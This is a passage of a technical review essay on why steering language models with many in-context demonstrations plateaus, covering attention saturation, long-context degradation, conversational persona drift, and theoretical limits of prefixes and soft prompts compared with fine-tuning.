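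Multiplying the attention scores by too little leaves attention spread out, while multiplying them by too much collapses it onto one token. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right multiplier depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one. Qwen-7B-Chat predicted long texts best with a multiplier that grew roughly as (log n)² or slightly faster, while a small GPT model trained from scratch learned one that grew roughly as the square root of log n. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a multiplier that grows as log n for one mathematical model of the scores, and *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives one that grows as a power of n for another.

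### Which effect matters for steering

Steering usually depends on what the demonstrations have in common. If 190 demonstrations are all formal, their average is formal too, even if each one gets very little attention weight. In this case, steering is limited by saturation rather than by the dispersion of attention.

A feature that appears in only one demonstration, however, would have less effect as ordinary demonstrations were added. Suppose one demonstration shows how to decline a request politely. With equal scores, as in the earlier example, its share of attention would be 5% in a prompt with ten demonstrations and 0.5% in a prompt with 190. If a head gave that demonstration a lead of 5 when the new request called for a refusal, its share would be 89% among ten and 43% among 190. Sharpening would protect the feature much better than equal scores do, but not completely.

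Scalable-Softmax would therefore help most with rare features, but it wouldn't remove saturation. If the demonstrations and the rest of the prompt have equal scores, multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the attention shares unchanged. If the demonstrations score higher, the multiplication makes their share saturate sooner.

How equal the scores are seems to depend on the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues measured how evenly function-vector heads spread their attention over up to ten examples, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. On ordinary tasks the figure stayed above 0.95, despite some preference for recent examples. For their mixed prompts, in which clear examples outweigh ambiguous ones, reading the examples in context lowered it by about 0.08 to 0.15. Equal scores are a fair approximation for interchangeable demonstrations, at least in short prompts with one-word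 answers. Training a prompt directly can produce much more selective attention. In *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023) prove for a one-layer model that a trained prompt vector can pick out the few relevant tokens, but people who write demonstrations don't choose the vectors.

### Many heads, many layers and rescaling

A real model has hundreds of heads, and each may weigh the rest of the prompt differently. Suppose the rest of the prompt weighs as much as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations in four different heads. The demonstrations' average share of attention is then 15% with one demonstration, 38% with ten, 62% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 23 percentage points, so the average doesn't plateau over this range, even though each head saturates. An early plateau requires the heads that matter for the behaviour to saturate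 at similar numbers of demonstrations, or something else to flatten their combined effect.

The limit on the push applies within each layer, not to the whole model. In later layers, a demonstration's value vectors already contain information from earlier demonstrations, so the demonstration average can change as the prompt grows. Later layers can also amplify a small push. Even so, proofs about what prompts can't do start from the fact that added tokens leave the relative attention weights of the other tokens unchanged.

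Rescaling after attention could flatten the curve earlier. Transformers usually rescale a token's vector to a standard size before the next component uses it. Yu and Ha found that such a step could erase the information about quantity that their method had added. For steering, suppose the token's vector is (1, 0), the full push from the demonstrations is (0, 4), and the rest of the prompt still draws as much attention as 10 demonstrations. The demonstrations then receive 23% of the attention when there are three of them, 75% when there are 30 and 96% when there are 250. After the vector is rescaled to length one, its second number is 0.68, 0.95 and 0.97 respectively. A strong push can therefore have nearly its full effect long before the demonstrations receive nearly all the attention.

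### Which behaviour curves the arithmetic reproduces

Nobody seems to have measured these attention shares in a steered model while its behaviour levelled off. The arithmetic illustrates a possible mechanism, but it can at most produce curves of the right shape.

Dividing attention in this way can produce the AlpacaEval curve for Llama. Suppose the win rate rises from 3.0% towards 15.6% in proportion to the demonstrations' share of attention, and the rest of the prompt receives as much attention as 1.2 demonstrations. The predicted win rates are then 8.7%, 12.0%, 14.3% and 15.3% with 1, 3, 10 and 50 demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues measured 8.7%, 11.6%, 15.1% and 15.5%. This match is weak evidence, since many formulas with two free constants would fit a curve that rises early and flattens.

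If the rest of the prompt had the weight of 10 demonstrations instead of 1.2, the demonstrations' share of attention would rise from 75% to 96% as their number grew from 30 to 250. Without rescaling, the scores should then have kept rising visibly.

A weight as low as 1.2 is conceivable because SkillMix demonstrations are long, at roughly 600 tokens each. Persona demonstrations are far shorter, so it would take many more of them to match the weight of the same surrounding text. This could be tested with shorter demonstrations that show a style just as clearly. If attention shares determine where a curve flattens, the curve should flatten only after more of these shorter demonstrations.

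Saturation can also produce the persona curves, which simple averaging could not easily explain, because the push keeps growing as the demonstrations take weight from the rest of the prompt. Suppose the log-odds of an in-character answer start at −4, the full push adds 10, and the rest of the prompt weighs as much as 10 demonstrations. The model then reaches even odds after about 7 demonstrations and a probability above 99% by 128. Activation steering that subtracts 2 from the log-odds delays even odds to 15 demonstrations, much like the delays Bigelow and colleagues observed, but still allows a probability of nearly 98%.

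The two accounts differ under stronger steering. In one, with steering worth −8, the log-odds could never rise above −2, a probability of 0.12, whereas in Bigelow and colleagues' formula a long enough prompt can overcome steering of any strength. Their data can't show which is right, because their formula stopped fitting the answers under strong steering.

Saturation alone can't explain why Gemini gave less harmful financial advice after eight demonstrations, because the demonstrations' share of attention only rises as their number grows. Equal attention scores also can't explain why accuracy on Banking-77 keeps rising as the number of demonstrations reaches the thousands, since the one message worth copying would have almost no weight. Some heads must be giving that message a much higher score than the rest.

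## Failures to use a long prompt

A model may fail to use demonstrations even when it can attend to them. In a long prompt, it might not find the useful ones, or it might find them and still reply no better. The extra text may also make replies worse, regardless of its content. If any of this causes the plateau, a demonstration's effect should depend on its position and on how many tokens surround it. Scores should also fall in very long prompts, because the harm would keep growing after new demonstrations had stopped adding information. The Bayesian law rules out such a decline.

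### Finding information in a long prompt

In 2023, researchers reported that models answered questions worst when the relevant passage was near the middle of a long prompt, an effect they called "lost in the middle". *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) notes that the easiest places are the beginning and the end. If the same holds for demonstrations, adding more lengthens the middle of the prompt, where they have the least effect, while the first and last few keep most of the influence.

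Models soon learned to find a hidden sentence almost perfectly when it shared words with the question. *NoLiMa* (2025) tests them without those shared words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The benchmark has 58 such pairs and places each hidden sentence at 26 positions in text from books. *NoLiMa* reports that with 32,000 tokens of text, 11 models scored less than half their short-text scores, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

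Small models do much worse. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model represents token positions, raised these scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the model still lost about half its score as the text grew.

The strongest models have improved quickly on a related test, MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar items, such as poems on the same topic, and the model has to reproduce a particular one. With eight items and up to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% in March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens and 100% on prompts half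 as long. On harder tests, scores still fall as prompts get longer. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on GraphWalks, which involves tracing links through a network, with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million.

Combining many items is also harder than finding one, and it is closer to what a prompt full of demonstrations requires. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of short texts from in-context learning datasets. It removed the labels and asked questions such as which label would be the most common. Most models scored below 50% with 128,000 tokens. Putting the correct labels back raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the models had more trouble picking out and counting the texts than classifying them.

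GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, but with 256,000 tokens of Oolong it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, so it answered about twice as many correctly overall. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of the questions at that length because it used up its output limit on reasoning. These failures come from the difficulty of the questions, so they are weak evidence about prompts that demonstrate a style. Steering also requires less than counting does, because if every demonstration is polite and well organised, a model that reads only a tenth of them properly can still pick up the manner.

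### Harm from length alone

Du and colleagues tested whether a long prompt hurts performance even when the model can retrieve all the information it needs. They took short problems and put irrelevant essays between the information and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could recite the information word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as often as without the essays, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

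Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task for Llama and for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. It also fell when they put the spaces at the start of the prompt and kept the information right next to the question, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. In the strictest version they masked the padding, so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. Llama's accuracy, in per cent, was:

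| Task | No padding | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 |

Dispersion of attention can't explain these losses, because softmax divides attention weight among the same tokens as in the short prompt. Only the distance between the information and the question has changed. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such losses to training, in which models see some distances far more often than others.

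These experiments do not quite test "length alone". A prompt with 30,000 blank spaces in the middle is also very unlike ordinary text, and some of the harm may come from that. A prompt of 50 demonstrations has no such gap, and its last demonstration is right next to the new request. The harm was also much smaller in larger models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on adding numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics and lost 3.9 on the multiple-choice questions.

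The researchers' simple remedy was to have the model recite the relevant information, then give it a new, short prompt containing only the recital and the problem. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The counterpart for steering would be to have a model describe the style of 200 demonstrations and then answer from the description alone.

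*Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their inputs got longer, even on simple tasks such as repeating words.

### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

The clearest decline in accuracy with more demonstrations comes from mathematics. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, growing numbers of solved problems and averaged 20 runs per setting. Each model's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. They then tested two versions of Qwen2.5 built for prompts of up to a million tokens, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on up to 1,300 examples. Both models' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, although the larger model held up better throughout.

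Hu and colleagues suggest that so many examples may exceed the model's attention capacity or interfere with generalisation. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the number of examples and the number of tokens rose together. It also measures accuracy on mathematics, where Gemini 1.5 Pro had likewise peaked at about 125 examples. The sharp drop comes very late. If a solved problem takes 300 tokens, 900 of them take 270,000, more than twice what Llama's context window can hold.

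For behaviour, the best evidence of decline comes from a remark about method by Arora and colleagues. They filled each model's context window with demonstrations, including those from the persona questionnaires, and recorded the probability of every demonstrated answer. Many models got worse near the end of the window, so the researchers fitted their curves to only the first 90% of it. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it excluded the data where harm from length would be easiest to see. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B declined even within that 90%.

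Models may perform poorly when tokens are separated by distances that were rare in training, which could explain a decline near the end of the context window but not a curve that flattens while most of the window is still empty.

### Drift in long conversations

A behaviour can also fade while the text that produced it is still in the prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "always reply in French". At each round they replaced the latest message with a test question and had a short program score the reply from 0 to 1, for instance by the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less as the rounds went on and began to follow the other chatbot's,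 which it had never seen. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its system prompt.

They propose that attention decay causes the drift. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped each time the other speaker took a turn. It stayed almost constant within a single reply, which rules out the simplest explanation, that every new token dilutes the system prompt equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results show only that drift and attention decay occur together. They then artificially increased attention to the system prompt, which kept the chatbot closer to its instructions and reduced its general performance less than two other methods did. This makes it more plausible that attention decay contributed to the drift, but extra attention could help even if something else had caused it.

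The chatbot adopts its partner's manner, which suggests another cause. Every message from the partner demonstrates behaviour different from the chatbot's, so a model that learns from its context should drift towards that behaviour. But Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had no instruction, and concluded that the instruction did not account for the drift.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes later studies that found similar declines in other models, which eventually returned to their default manner. Drift depends on the subject of a conversation as well as its length. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes work that found drift along one direction in a model's activations, the "Assistant Axis", particularly in conversations about the model's own nature or with vulnerable users.

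*ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 frontier models through long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially from the expected manner and others hardly at all, and neither the company behind a model nor its reasoning ability predicted how far it would drift. Compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, did not reliably undo the drift. Shortening the session should have helped if length itself were the cause, but the summary may have preserved whatever had changed the model's manner. Repeating the instruction restored the expected manner on the test questions.

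Attention decay can explain why a prompted style wears off over a long conversation, but not why the thirtieth demonstration adds so little to the first reply. Suppose ten demonstrations get half of a head's attention at the start of a conversation. If later messages increase the total attention weight on the rest of the prompt ninefold, the demonstrations' share falls to 10%. Adding demonstrations instead raises their share, so on this account their effect should grow.

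### Copying words from the prompt

More demonstrations also add more words unrelated to the new request, and models tend to repeat words just because they have appeared. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (*Better and Worse with Scale*, 2026) measured this tendency, called contextual entrainment, by putting a word or sentence before an unfinished factual statement, such as "Calculator. The capital of Germany is". They recorded how much adding "Calculator" raised that word's score before softmax.

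In the Cerebras-GPT models, the boost from a random word grew from 0.82 in the smallest model, with 111 million weights, to 1.97 in the largest, with 13 billion. These boosts multiplied the odds of that word against an unaffected word by 2.3 and 7.2. But the boost to a false answer after a statement such as "Germany's capital is Munich" fell from an average of 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. The Pythia models showed both trends too. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they know, and that a random word doesn't create such a conflict.

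Copying could help steering at first, since repeating a typical opening or layout is part of adopting a style. It could hurt later if phrases from demonstrations about computer courses or holiday plans leaked into unrelated replies. But these prompts contained only one short addition, so the experiment doesn't show whether copying grows with the number of demonstrations. The largest model was also small by current standards. To check for leakage, one could count the unusual words that each reply collected by Zhao and colleagues shares with its own prompt, and compare that with the number it shares with the prompts for other replies.

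### Whether length causes the plateau at 10 to 30 demonstrations

Ten SkillMix demonstrations take up about 6,000 tokens and thirty take up about 18,000. Llama's scores therefore flattened with at least 85% of its context window still empty, so a lack of room can't have caused the plateau.

Unused space in the context window is weaker evidence against harm from length, because Du and colleagues measured large losses at 7,500 tokens in the instruct version of the same model. Each new demonstration after the first ten or so may help, while the added length takes the benefit away. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly from 30 demonstrations to 100 or more to keep the curve flat. The slight fall in Llama's scores past 100 demonstrations is easier to attribute to length.

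Another version of this explanation doesn't require such a coincidence. If a model can make good use of only the last 15,000 tokens before a request, it can make good use of only about 25 SkillMix demonstrations, however many the prompt contains. The curve would then flatten without falling, and with shorter demonstrations the plateau would start at a higher number of demonstrations. The explanation based on attention shares predicts the same shift, so testing shorter demonstrations alone could not distinguish the two.

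Both versions fit poorly with existing results. With up to 50 demonstrations, Mistral's first-reply scores were almost the same after fine-tuning as with prompting. The fine-tuned model read only the request, so a long prompt could not have limited its scores. Training on so few examples may have a separate weakness that happens to be equally large, but the simpler explanation is that 50 demonstrations give either method little usable information beyond what 20 give.

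With carefully chosen demonstrations, performance also plateaued at much shorter prompt lengths. If the number of tokens set the limit, better demonstrations should have raised the plateau but not made it occur so early.

Llama can also use much longer prompts. In experiments by Upasani and colleagues, the instruct version's accuracy on Banking-77 was still rising slightly as the prompt grew from about 90,000 tokens to the full window. So useful information beyond the first 18,000 tokens can still improve the score. This doesn't prove that models could pick up a subtle feature of style from the same distance, because matching a bank message to a similar one is the kind of search they do best.

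Length therefore seems unlikely to cause the plateau in instruction following, though it may well lower scores in prompts of a hundred demonstrations or more. But a fall in scores doesn't prove that length caused it. Gemini gave less reckless financial advice as demonstrations were added, but its expression of false beliefs showed no comparable drop over the same range.

### Separating length from information

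The direct way to measure harm from length is to keep the demonstrations the same and add neutral text. Let S(30, short) be the score with 30 demonstrations, S(30, long) the score with the same 30 padded to the length of 200, and S(200, long) the score with 200 real ones. The change between 30 and 200 demonstrations then splits into two parts:

S(200, long) − S(30, short) = [S(200, long) − S(30, long)] − [S(30, short) − S(30, long)]

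The first bracket is the effect of the extra demonstrations at a fixed length, and the second is the effect of the added length. If the three scores were 7.4, 7.0 and 7.4, the curve would be flat because a gain of 0.4 from the demonstrations offset an equal loss from the length. If padding left the score at 7.4, the extra demonstrations would be adding nothing.

A careful test would place padding both at the start of the prompt and between the demonstrations and the request. Padding at the start only adds tokens, while padding in between also moves the demonstrations further from the request. The test would use both unrelated prose and blank spaces as padding, because prose may distract the model and blank spaces are unnatural.

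Yuan and colleagues came close to this when they added blank spaces to 100 demonstrations, but their task was counting letters, which requires a model to track the request closely. Padding may have less effect on a model that only has to keep up a polite tone.

Repeating demonstrations comes closer to a real long prompt, since the added text has the same form and style as the original. Researchers could compare 30 demonstrations, the same 30 repeated until they fill the space of 200, and 200 different ones. If the last two prompts scored the same, variety would be adding nothing at that length. Ghosh and colleagues got worse results when they repeated examples, which suggests that length or repetition hurts performance. However, repetition may also make a model more likely to copy an answer that appears seven times.

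A third control is needed to test the effect of position. Shuffling a set of similar demonstrations reveals little, because one polite answer replaces another. A more informative test for style would use a prompt of 100 demonstrations in which only one has a distinctive feature, such as ending with a question, and move that one from the start to the middle and the end. If its effect were strong only near the request, the model would be underusing early demonstrations. If its effect were equally weak everywhere, the other 99 demonstrations would be outweighing it, and moving it closer to the request wouldn't help.

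## Behaviours that no prompt can produce in a fixed model

Even if better attention and longer context windows fixed the failures that come with long prompts, some behaviours might still be impossible to produce with any prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Steering towards such a behaviour would plateau before the model fully produced it, however good the demonstrations were, while fine-tuning might still succeed.

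Most research on this question uses trained prompts instead of demonstrations. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that replace word vectors at the model's input. Researchers find these vectors by gradient descent, and the vectors don't have to match any word. Prefix-tuning trains separate vectors for every layer. Every word prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix. So if no prefix can produce a behaviour, no set of demonstrations placed before a request can produce it either.

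*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows by counting how much more a soft prompt, made of trained vectors, can express than a prompt made of tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^n prompts of n tokens. There are V^V ways to assign a one-token reply to every one-token request, so a prompt needs at least V tokens (32,000 for LLaMA-7B) to distinguish them all. A transformer with suitable weights can follow any of these assignments when given a single trained vector. Arbitrary assignments are an extreme case, though, because a behaviour such as politeness is one rule that covers every request, and a few words can name it.

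### What a prefix can change in one layer

Suppose an attention head reads three tokens of a request whose exponentiated scores are 6, 3 and 1. Their attention weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If a prefix adds 10 to the total, the three weights fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, and the prefix gets the other 50%. The first token still has twice the weight of the second and six times that of the third.

The prefix changes only the total that every weight is divided by. If p is the prefix's share of the attention, then

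new weight of a request token = (1 − p) × old weight

A prefix therefore cannot reverse the order in which a head ranks the tokens of the request. Fine-tuning changes the matrices that compute the scores, so it could reverse that order, for example by turning 6, 3 and 1 into 1, 3 and 6.

Like demonstrations, a prefix pushes the head's output towards the average of the prefix's value vectors. With a prefix of one vector, that average never changes, so the request affects only the strength of the push, not its direction. A prefix of n vectors can push in up to n independent directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the split of attention among the prefix positions was nearly the same for every input, so most of those directions went unused.

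### Known skills and new ones

The same researchers tested the practical effect of this restriction by training small transformers on lists of digits and then trying to teach them a different task. The counting task replaces each digit with the number of times it appears in the list.

| What the model had learned | Layers | Target | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
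| Sorting upwards | 1 | Sorting downwards | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | 1 | Any one of the four | 90–98% | – |
| The same four | 40 | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 93% | – |
| The same four | 40 | Counting | 1% | – |
| The same four | 4 | Counting | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

The model that had learned only to sort in ascending order attended first to the smallest digits. Sorting in descending order requires attending first to the largest, and the prefix could not make the model do this. Without a prefix, the model that had learned four skills applied one of them at random, so it got each task right about a quarter of the time. Its heads could already attend to the digits in every order these skills required, so a prefix of one vector was enough to select a skill. A longer prefix could also combine two skills that the model had never used together.

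In the last row, the prefix and the LoRA had the same number of trainable values, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of them. The LoRA changed only the MLPs and left the attention matrices as they were, so it must have made counting possible by changing what the MLPs passed to later layers.

Training didn't find a working prefix in these cases, but one might still exist. The models were also trained on extremely narrow data. A language model's training data includes lists sorted in both directions and much else, so far fewer tasks should be completely new to it.

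### Whether the limit survives in deep models

The proof holds for a single layer. In the next layer, the request's tokens already carry the push from the prefix, and this can change their ranking. Leaving out the MLP and the residual connection, and assuming that every token gives the prefix a share p, the new score of a token in the second layer is

(1 − p)² × old score + p(1 − p) × match between the prefix's push and that token + terms that are the same for every token

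Suppose p is 0.5 and two tokens have old scores of 2 and 1. The prefix's push matches the first token with a strength of 0 and the second with a strength of 4. Leaving out the terms they share, their new scores are 0.5 and 1.25. The first token used to get 2.7 times as much attention as the second, and now it gets less than half as much. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but point out that a prefix can only make particular tokens stand out and can't directly change which pairs of tokens match each other, whereas fine-tuning can.

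In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed attention patterns can't explain why prefix-tuning does badly on current language models. After training on one example per category, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 67.4% on questions about dates with LoRA and 21.3% with a prefix. On sorting encyclopedia entries by subject, it scored 90.1% with LoRA and 61.3% with a prefix. The gaps on the same tasks were smaller for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, at 9.4 and 7.5 points.

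Plots of the last layer's attention, excluding attention to the prefix itself, show that the prefix clearly changed how the other tokens attended to one another. Prefixes also changed a middle layer's activations far more than LoRA did, yet gave worse results. On a measure of similarity to the original Qwen model's activations, where identical activations score 1, the model with LoRA scored 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors scored 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796.

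The attention plots come from only two inputs, and the similarity scores would fall even if a prefix only added a constant offset. This evidence shows that a prefix can change attention in a deep model, but not that it can produce whichever attention pattern a new behaviour requires.

Wang and colleagues instead blame competition between the prefix and the request. The two share one softmax, so when either is long, it leaves little attention for the other. When they moved the prefix's contribution outside the softmax, accuracy on the date questions rose from 21.3% to 71.2%. But they also replaced the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix, which may account for some of the improvement. They cite earlier studies in which prefix-tuning stopped improving, or got worse, as the prefixes grew longer. If those results hold, prompts can plateau even when gradient descent has chosen every vector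 in them.

### Transformers that can follow any prompt

Other proofs seem to contradict the idea of a limit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if it has the right prefix. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it has the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer approximate any reasonably smooth function, even if the transformer's weights are random.

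Their construction uses the prompt as a table of examples. Each prompt vector stands for an input x_i and the value y_i that the function should have there. They choose the vectors so that the attention scores measure distance, and for a new input x the output is close to

sum of y_i × exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²) / sum of exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

This is an average of the stored values, weighted towards nearby examples, and h sets how near they have to be. The method relies entirely on how the request attends to the prompt and does not change attention within the request. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers both earlier papers, reconciles their results in the same way. Petrov had set out to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit but proved the opposite.

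Such tables can become very long. Hsu and Lai show that when the examples are noisy, the function has no sudden jumps and the inputs vary in d independent ways, the error with n prompt vectors shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2 + d)). Halving the error takes 4 times as many vectors if d is 2, and 2,048 times as many if d is 20. Requests to a chatbot vary in many more than 20 ways, so a model that used its prompt only as a table would improve too slowly for anyone to notice.

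The proofs also don't cover models pretrained on text. Petrov's constructions use hand-picked weights, and the thesis leaves open whether gradient descent ever finds weights like them. Hsu and Lai use random, untrained weights and get their prompt vectors by solving equations that involve those weights, which nobody can do by choosing demonstrations. It is also easy to find weights for which no prompt works. For example, if all information has to pass through an MLP matrix of zeros, no prefix can recover it. What a prompt can do therefore depends on the model's particular weights, and above all on how pretraining has shaped them.

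### What an ideal predictor can be prompted to do

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) assumes that pretraining has succeeded completely, so that a model trained on sequences from many tasks predicts each new sequence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. A prompt then only gives the model evidence. The paper examines whether any evidence would make the model predict a target as well as a model designed for that target.

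If the target is a single task from pretraining, a long enough prompt is sufficient, because the posterior converges on the concept that fits best. It is harder to prompt for a mixture of tasks, where the model must infer which task each new sequence comes from, or for a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining. A coin that lands on heads 37.2% of the time wouldn't count as new in this sense to a model trained on coins with a wide range of biases, even if that exact bias never appeared in training.

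Genewein and colleagues tested these claims on a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the best possible prediction for the probability that the next flip is heads is then (k + 1)/(n + 2).

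Their first target was a single coin that lands on heads 20% of the time. With a prefix of six flips, the closest predictions are 0.125, after six tails, and 0.25, after one head and five tails. The prediction would also keep moving with each new flip. A prefix of 1,000 flips with 200 heads would bring it to 0.2006 and hold it there. The researchers found that a soft prompt of only six vectors made both networks predict this coin optimally, while the best of the 64 possible six-flip prefixes did not. Trained vectors can evidently supply much more evidence than the same number of ordinary tokens.

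### A mixture of two coins

In the second target, half the sequences come from a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads and half from one with a 0.8 chance. Before the first flip, the right prediction is 0.5. If the first flip is heads, the second coin becomes four times as likely as the first, and the prediction should be

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The pretrained predictor has to produce this behaviour from a prefix. A prefix with more heads than tails would favour one of the coins before the sequence began, so a balanced prefix is the natural choice. The table shows the probability of heads on the next flip.

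| Flips in the new sequence | Two-coin target | No prefix | 3 heads and 3 tails first | 50 heads and 50 tails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 8 heads and 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Balanced prefixes make the predictions worse, and longer ones make them worse still. An equal number of heads and tails shifts the predictor's posterior towards a fair coin, but the target contains no fair coins. Because the predictor starts from a uniform prior, its posterior always has a single peak, so it cannot match the target's two peaks at 0.2 and 0.8. Lengthening the prefix only narrows that single peak.

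None of the four kinds of prefix that Genewein and colleagues tried reached the best possible score on this target. The soft prompt came closest and improved on the untuned networks. Extending the prefixes from 6 to 25 vectors didn't close the gap. Full fine-tuning reached the best possible score on both networks, and so did LoRA on the transformer, the only network on which the researchers could use it. Both methods still performed well on sequences of 200 flips, although the tuning sequences had only 50.

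When given a soft prompt, a transformer with random weights also came close to the best score on the two-coin target, though only on sequences no longer than those used in tuning. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out good predictions for two coins. In the pretrained network, the obstacle seems to be the single-peaked distributions over coin bias that it learned from pretraining on all kinds of coin.

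### From coins to personas

The closest parallel in steering is a model that should pick one of two personas at random for each conversation and keep to it. Suppose half the conversations should have a friendly assistant and half a curt one, and each assistant stays in character in 90% of its replies. A friendly first reply should then raise the chance of a friendly second one to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

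A developer might try to achieve this with equal numbers of friendly and curt demonstrations. This would work if the two personas were the model's only concepts, because the demonstrations would cancel out. But the model has probably also learned a third concept from its training data, that of a writer whose manner varies from one reply to the next. If that concept makes each manner equally likely, it fits three friendly and three curt demonstrations about 21 times as well as either persona does. With ten of each, it fits about 27,000 times as well. The model would then switch between manners within a conversation, and extra demonstrations would raise the probability it assigns to the third concept.

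Refusing some requests and helping with others can be a single task, even though it looks like a mixture, because the request determines which response is right and the model doesn't have to commit to a hidden choice. Base models have learned from plenty of text in which one person answers some questions and declines others, and a prompt can call up that pattern. URIAL's prompt did so in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where a base model scored high on both safety and helpfulness. A persona that is formal with strangers and relaxed with friends can also be a single task, as can a style that uses tables only for comparisons.

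Even real mixtures may be less of a problem for language models than for the coin predictor. Genewein and colleagues describe exceptions in which prompting can work, although they call most of them artificial. In one, pretraining sequences consist of segments, each generated by a fresh draw from the same mixture. The predictor can then learn the mixture from a long prompt of such segments. Books of interviews and archives of customer emails have roughly this structure, since each item has its own speaker who stays much the same throughout. In another, the prefix works as a program that specifies the mixture. An instruct model might respond similarly to a written instruction to choose one of two personas at random and stick to it.

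Researchers could test the first exception by filling a prompt with complete conversations, half friendly throughout and half curt throughout. They would then start several hundred new conversations and count how often the assistant's manner changed midway. A second prompt, with the same replies shuffled between conversations, would be the control.

### How often ordinary steering meets these limits

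Most steering aims at one consistent behaviour, so the limit on mixtures doesn't apply. It could matter when researchers want a model to simulate a population of survey respondents, each with stable opinions. Even then, they can use ordinary software to pick a respondent at random and put that person's description in the prompt, so the model has only one persona to follow.

It is much harder to judge whether a behaviour is substantially new. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to determine for the largest models, because nobody knows exactly which tasks their pretraining covered. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues predicted that prompting would fail to teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentences as examples. Petrov's thesis describes later work in which large commercial models came close to human performance on Kalamang,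 a language with a single published grammar book, when given parts of that book in their prompts. Follow-up work found that the gains came from the book's translated sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. In the thesis, Petrov claims only that prompting will "likely fail" on a completely unseen language.

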